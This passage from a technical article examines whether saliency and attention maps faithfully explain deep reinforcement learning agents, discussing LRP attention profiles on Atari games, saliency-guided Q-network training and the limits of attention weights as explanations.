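LRP also has to start from the difference between Q-values to explain the agent's choice. In the driving example, the basic rule assigns a relevance of 15 to the score and 0.02 to the car ahead when it starts from Q(left), but 0 and 0.04 when it starts from Q(left) − Q(right).

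### Following attention through training

The 2025 study measured how relevance shifted between objects as agents learned, rather than interpreting single maps. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and QR-DQN learn values (QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns for each action), while A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods. All the agents had the same layers up to the 512-unit layer before the output.

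For every agent, the researchers computed LRP maps of the same 50 labelled inputs, added up the relevance within each object and averaged the results into what they call a hierarchical attention profile. Because the inputs never changed, any change in the profile had to come from the network's weights.

In Breakout, all four algorithms shifted relevance from the bricks and the on-screen score towards the ball and paddle before their scores had noticeably improved. They later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN but only about 20% in A2C and PPO.

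The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward during much of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any algorithm. This makes it unlikely that an unfamiliar colour anywhere on the screen would have disrupted the value-based agents. Few studies of saliency maps include such a good behavioural test.

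Part of the cause seems to be the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. As its size increased from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps, the bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Each setting had only three agents.

The maps may also differ because the relevance starts from the network's whole output, as the paper's appendix describes. For DQN, this output is all the Q-values together, which consist mostly of the forecast they share. Bricks matter to that forecast because future points come from them, so a value-based network might mark them more than an actor would even if both chose their moves in the same way. But this can't explain differences between DQN agents that have the same kind of output and different buffers, or why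 new colours ruined the agents' play.

The researchers checked the findings with three other kinds of map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring. All three showed the same preference for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, although the exact shares differed. This is encouraging for gradient maps, since adding up saliency by object over 50 inputs seems to remove much of the noise that makes single maps hard to read. However, the researchers took the gradient of the 512-unit layer for these checks, so the maps show what the hidden units respond to but leave out the final weights that turn those units' outputs into Q-values. In one task outside Atari, a simulated arm pressing buttons, the researchers used LRP and found a significant difference between two groups of agents, but the gradient maps didn't confirm it.

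The study includes no separate test of a trained network with randomised weights. Following agents from the start of training partly serves the same purpose, because the early networks are close to random and their profiles differ from the later ones. But a profile still needs a baseline, because in a custom version of Pong described in an appendix, doubling the size of the ball substantially raised its share of relevance before the agent had learned anything.

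The researchers preferred LRP because it placed most of its relevance on objects in custom Pong, while the other methods put more than 60% on the background. That makes LRP maps easier to read, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. A map drawn by hand around the ball and paddles would also put all its relevance on objects, and if an agent steers by an empty lane, a faithful map should mark the background.

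The custom Pong experiments also compared maps with behaviour. Some A2C agents trained with a second ball that never earned reward, and others with one that earned reward for every hit. When 20 agents of each kind had to choose between the balls in 100 trials, they mostly went for the one with more relevance. The first group's maps still showed some relevance on the unrewarded ball, and these agents sometimes went after it.

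### Training the critic to use the pixels it marks

In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) use saliency maps to train an agent not to be distracted when the background changes. They tested the method on soft actor-critic (SAC), which controls continuous movements such as bending a joint. Its critic takes an image and an action and returns a Q-value, and a separate actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

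The method adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Make a guided backpropagation map of Q(s, a).
2. Keep the brightest 5% of the input values (2% in two of the tasks) and set the rest to zero. This amounts to multiplying the image by a mask *M* of ones and zeros.
3. Penalise the critic if the masked image gives a different Q-value.
4. Blend the original image with a random photograph and train the network to predict *M* from the blend.

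The penalty in step 3 is the consistency loss,

L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²],

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. The critic minimises its usual loss plus λL_C, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The loss in step 4 is

L_SL = E[BCE(M̂(τ(s), a), M)],

where τ(s) is the blended image, M̂ is the predicted mask and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. To do well, the network has to recognise the important parts of the scene despite the photograph.

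Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and catching a ball in a cup, always with the same background. They then tested the agents without further training. The "video easy" test replaces the background with a natural video, and "video hard" also replaces the ground and removes the shadows. Average returns over the five tasks, out of a possible 1,000, were:

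| Agent | Original background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SAC with both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On video hard, each loss alone adds about 240 points, and the two together add 621, well above the sum of their separate gains. The best earlier method, SVEA, which trains the critic on altered images without using maps, averaged 468. The gains were less uniform in two robot tasks. In one of the three test scenes for putting a peg in a box, the saliency-guided agent did worse than every other agent, though it had the best average over the three.

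Bertoin and colleagues argue that a network can be trained on its own early maps, even though these mean nothing, because the masked image still contains enough to learn from. The maps mark pixels scattered more or less at random, they argue, and neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. The masks improve as the critic does.

### Does better generalisation show that the maps are faithful?

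The consistency loss makes one kind of faithfulness more likely. If the loss is close to zero, the marked pixels are enough to reproduce the Q-value when everything else is black. This is like passing a one-step insertion test, at least on images like those in training. Bertoin and colleagues' evidence about the maps consists of pictures in which the marks lie on the robot and not on the video behind it. They also made maps with occlusion and guided Grad-CAM, to avoid judging the agent only by the kind of map it trained on.

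But a mask can reproduce a Q-value closely without preserving the agent's choice. Suppose the driving agent's mask has room for only one input. Keeping the score changes Q(left) from 15.02 to 15, a squared error of 0.0004, while keeping the car ahead changes it to 0.02, a squared error of 225. The loss therefore favours keeping the score, even though left and right then have the same Q-value and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Applying the loss to Q-value differences might prevent this in a network with separate actions. Bertoin and colleagues leave agents such as DQN to future work.

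The loss doesn't discourage shortcuts either. A Pong agent might find the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. If its map marks that paddle, hiding everything else leaves its Q-value unchanged, so the consistency loss is zero. Blending in photographs doesn't help, because the paddle remains visible. This training can teach an agent to ignore a changing background, but not to ignore an object that predicted reward throughout training.

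A later comparison suggests that generalisation and the quality of the maps can improve separately. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, compared the maps of several agents on video hard with the regions that matter to the task. One of their measures, the F1 score, is high only if most of the marked pixels lie in those regions and most of the regions are marked:

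| Agent | Average return on video hard | F1 score of the map |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 467 | 0.462 |
| Saliency-guided | 747 | 0.463 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 853 | 0.566 |

The saliency-guided agent earned 280 points more than SVEA with almost the same F1 score, though a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, improved from 0.833 to 0.862. The saliency-guided agent's returns are identical to the figures Bertoin and colleagues published, so the maps may come from different training runs than the returns. Like the test with chess experts, both measures compare a map with what people consider relevant, not with what the agent uses.

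Sun and colleagues apply the consistency loss to altered images as well as the originals. They also penalise the actor if its action probabilities change when the background does, and train the network to predict the next state and the reward. When they added these parts one at a time, the value losses raised SAC's average on video hard from 145 to 733, the penalty on the actor to 819, and the prediction task to 853.

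The gain from the actor's penalty illustrates that a critic can give two images similar values while the actor gives them different action probabilities. Sun and colleagues found that the earlier saliency-guided agent's action probabilities differed greatly between training and testing. They proved that the loss of return is at most a constant *C* times the largest such difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a discount factor of 0.99, *C* is 19,800 times the largest advantage, so the bound is of little use unless the two policies are almost identical, and the experiments support the penalty better than the theorem does.

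*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that train without any reward. These agents learn successor features ψ, which predict the discounted sum of certain features of future states. Once someone supplies a task as a vector *z*, the Q-value is ψ·z, and the agent can act without further training. The researchers mask each image with the gradient map of this Q-value. They then train the part of the network that processes images to predict, from the masked image, what happens next and which action the agent took.

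They tested it on 16 control tasks and report better results than earlier methods. In one walking-robot task, the new training made value estimates follow the actual returns more closely. This is evidence that the network predicts reward better, but only indirect evidence about the maps. The researchers say the maps the method starts from often highlight parts of the image that don't affect what happens next. The method can still work if the prediction task corrects the network during training, so a map can be useful in training without being a reliable explanation.

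Bertoin and colleagues also call their agents interpretable by design, because the network predicts its own map in the same forward pass that produces the action. This saves time, but the predicted map imitates a guided backpropagation map, so it is at best equally faithful and may be less faithful on unfamiliar screens.

### Attention inside the network

Some agents contain an attention module whose weights serve as a map. In a simple version, the network computes a list of features vᵢ for each position on a coarse grid, gives each position a weight αᵢ, and passes on the weighted sum

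c = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Unlike a saliency map made afterwards, they are part of the calculation, so a position with a weight of zero would contribute nothing to *c*. None of the attention-map claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey was supported by a further experiment, even though the weights look like a direct record of what the agent used.

A large weight needn't mean a large effect on the choice. If the Q-values are weighted sums of *c*, with weights u_a for action *a*, then

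Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σᵢ αᵢ(u_a − u_b)·vᵢ.

Suppose the position showing the score has an attention weight of 0.9 and raises both Q-values equally, while the position showing a car has a weight of 0.1 and favours left by 0.4. The attention map is nine times as bright at the score, but the whole preference for left, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, comes from the car. Plotting each position's weighted contribution to the preference, instead of its weight alone, would correct the error, provided that no nonlinear layers follow the attention module.

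Even these terms can't be traced directly to individual pixels. In the standard Atari network, each of the 7 by 7 positions after the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, nearly half the width of the screen, and neighbouring patches overlap. The weights also depend on one another, because they have to add up to 1. An enemy in a position with a low weight can still reduce the weights of other positions, and so change the action. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to remove the enemy and run the network again, letting the weights change.
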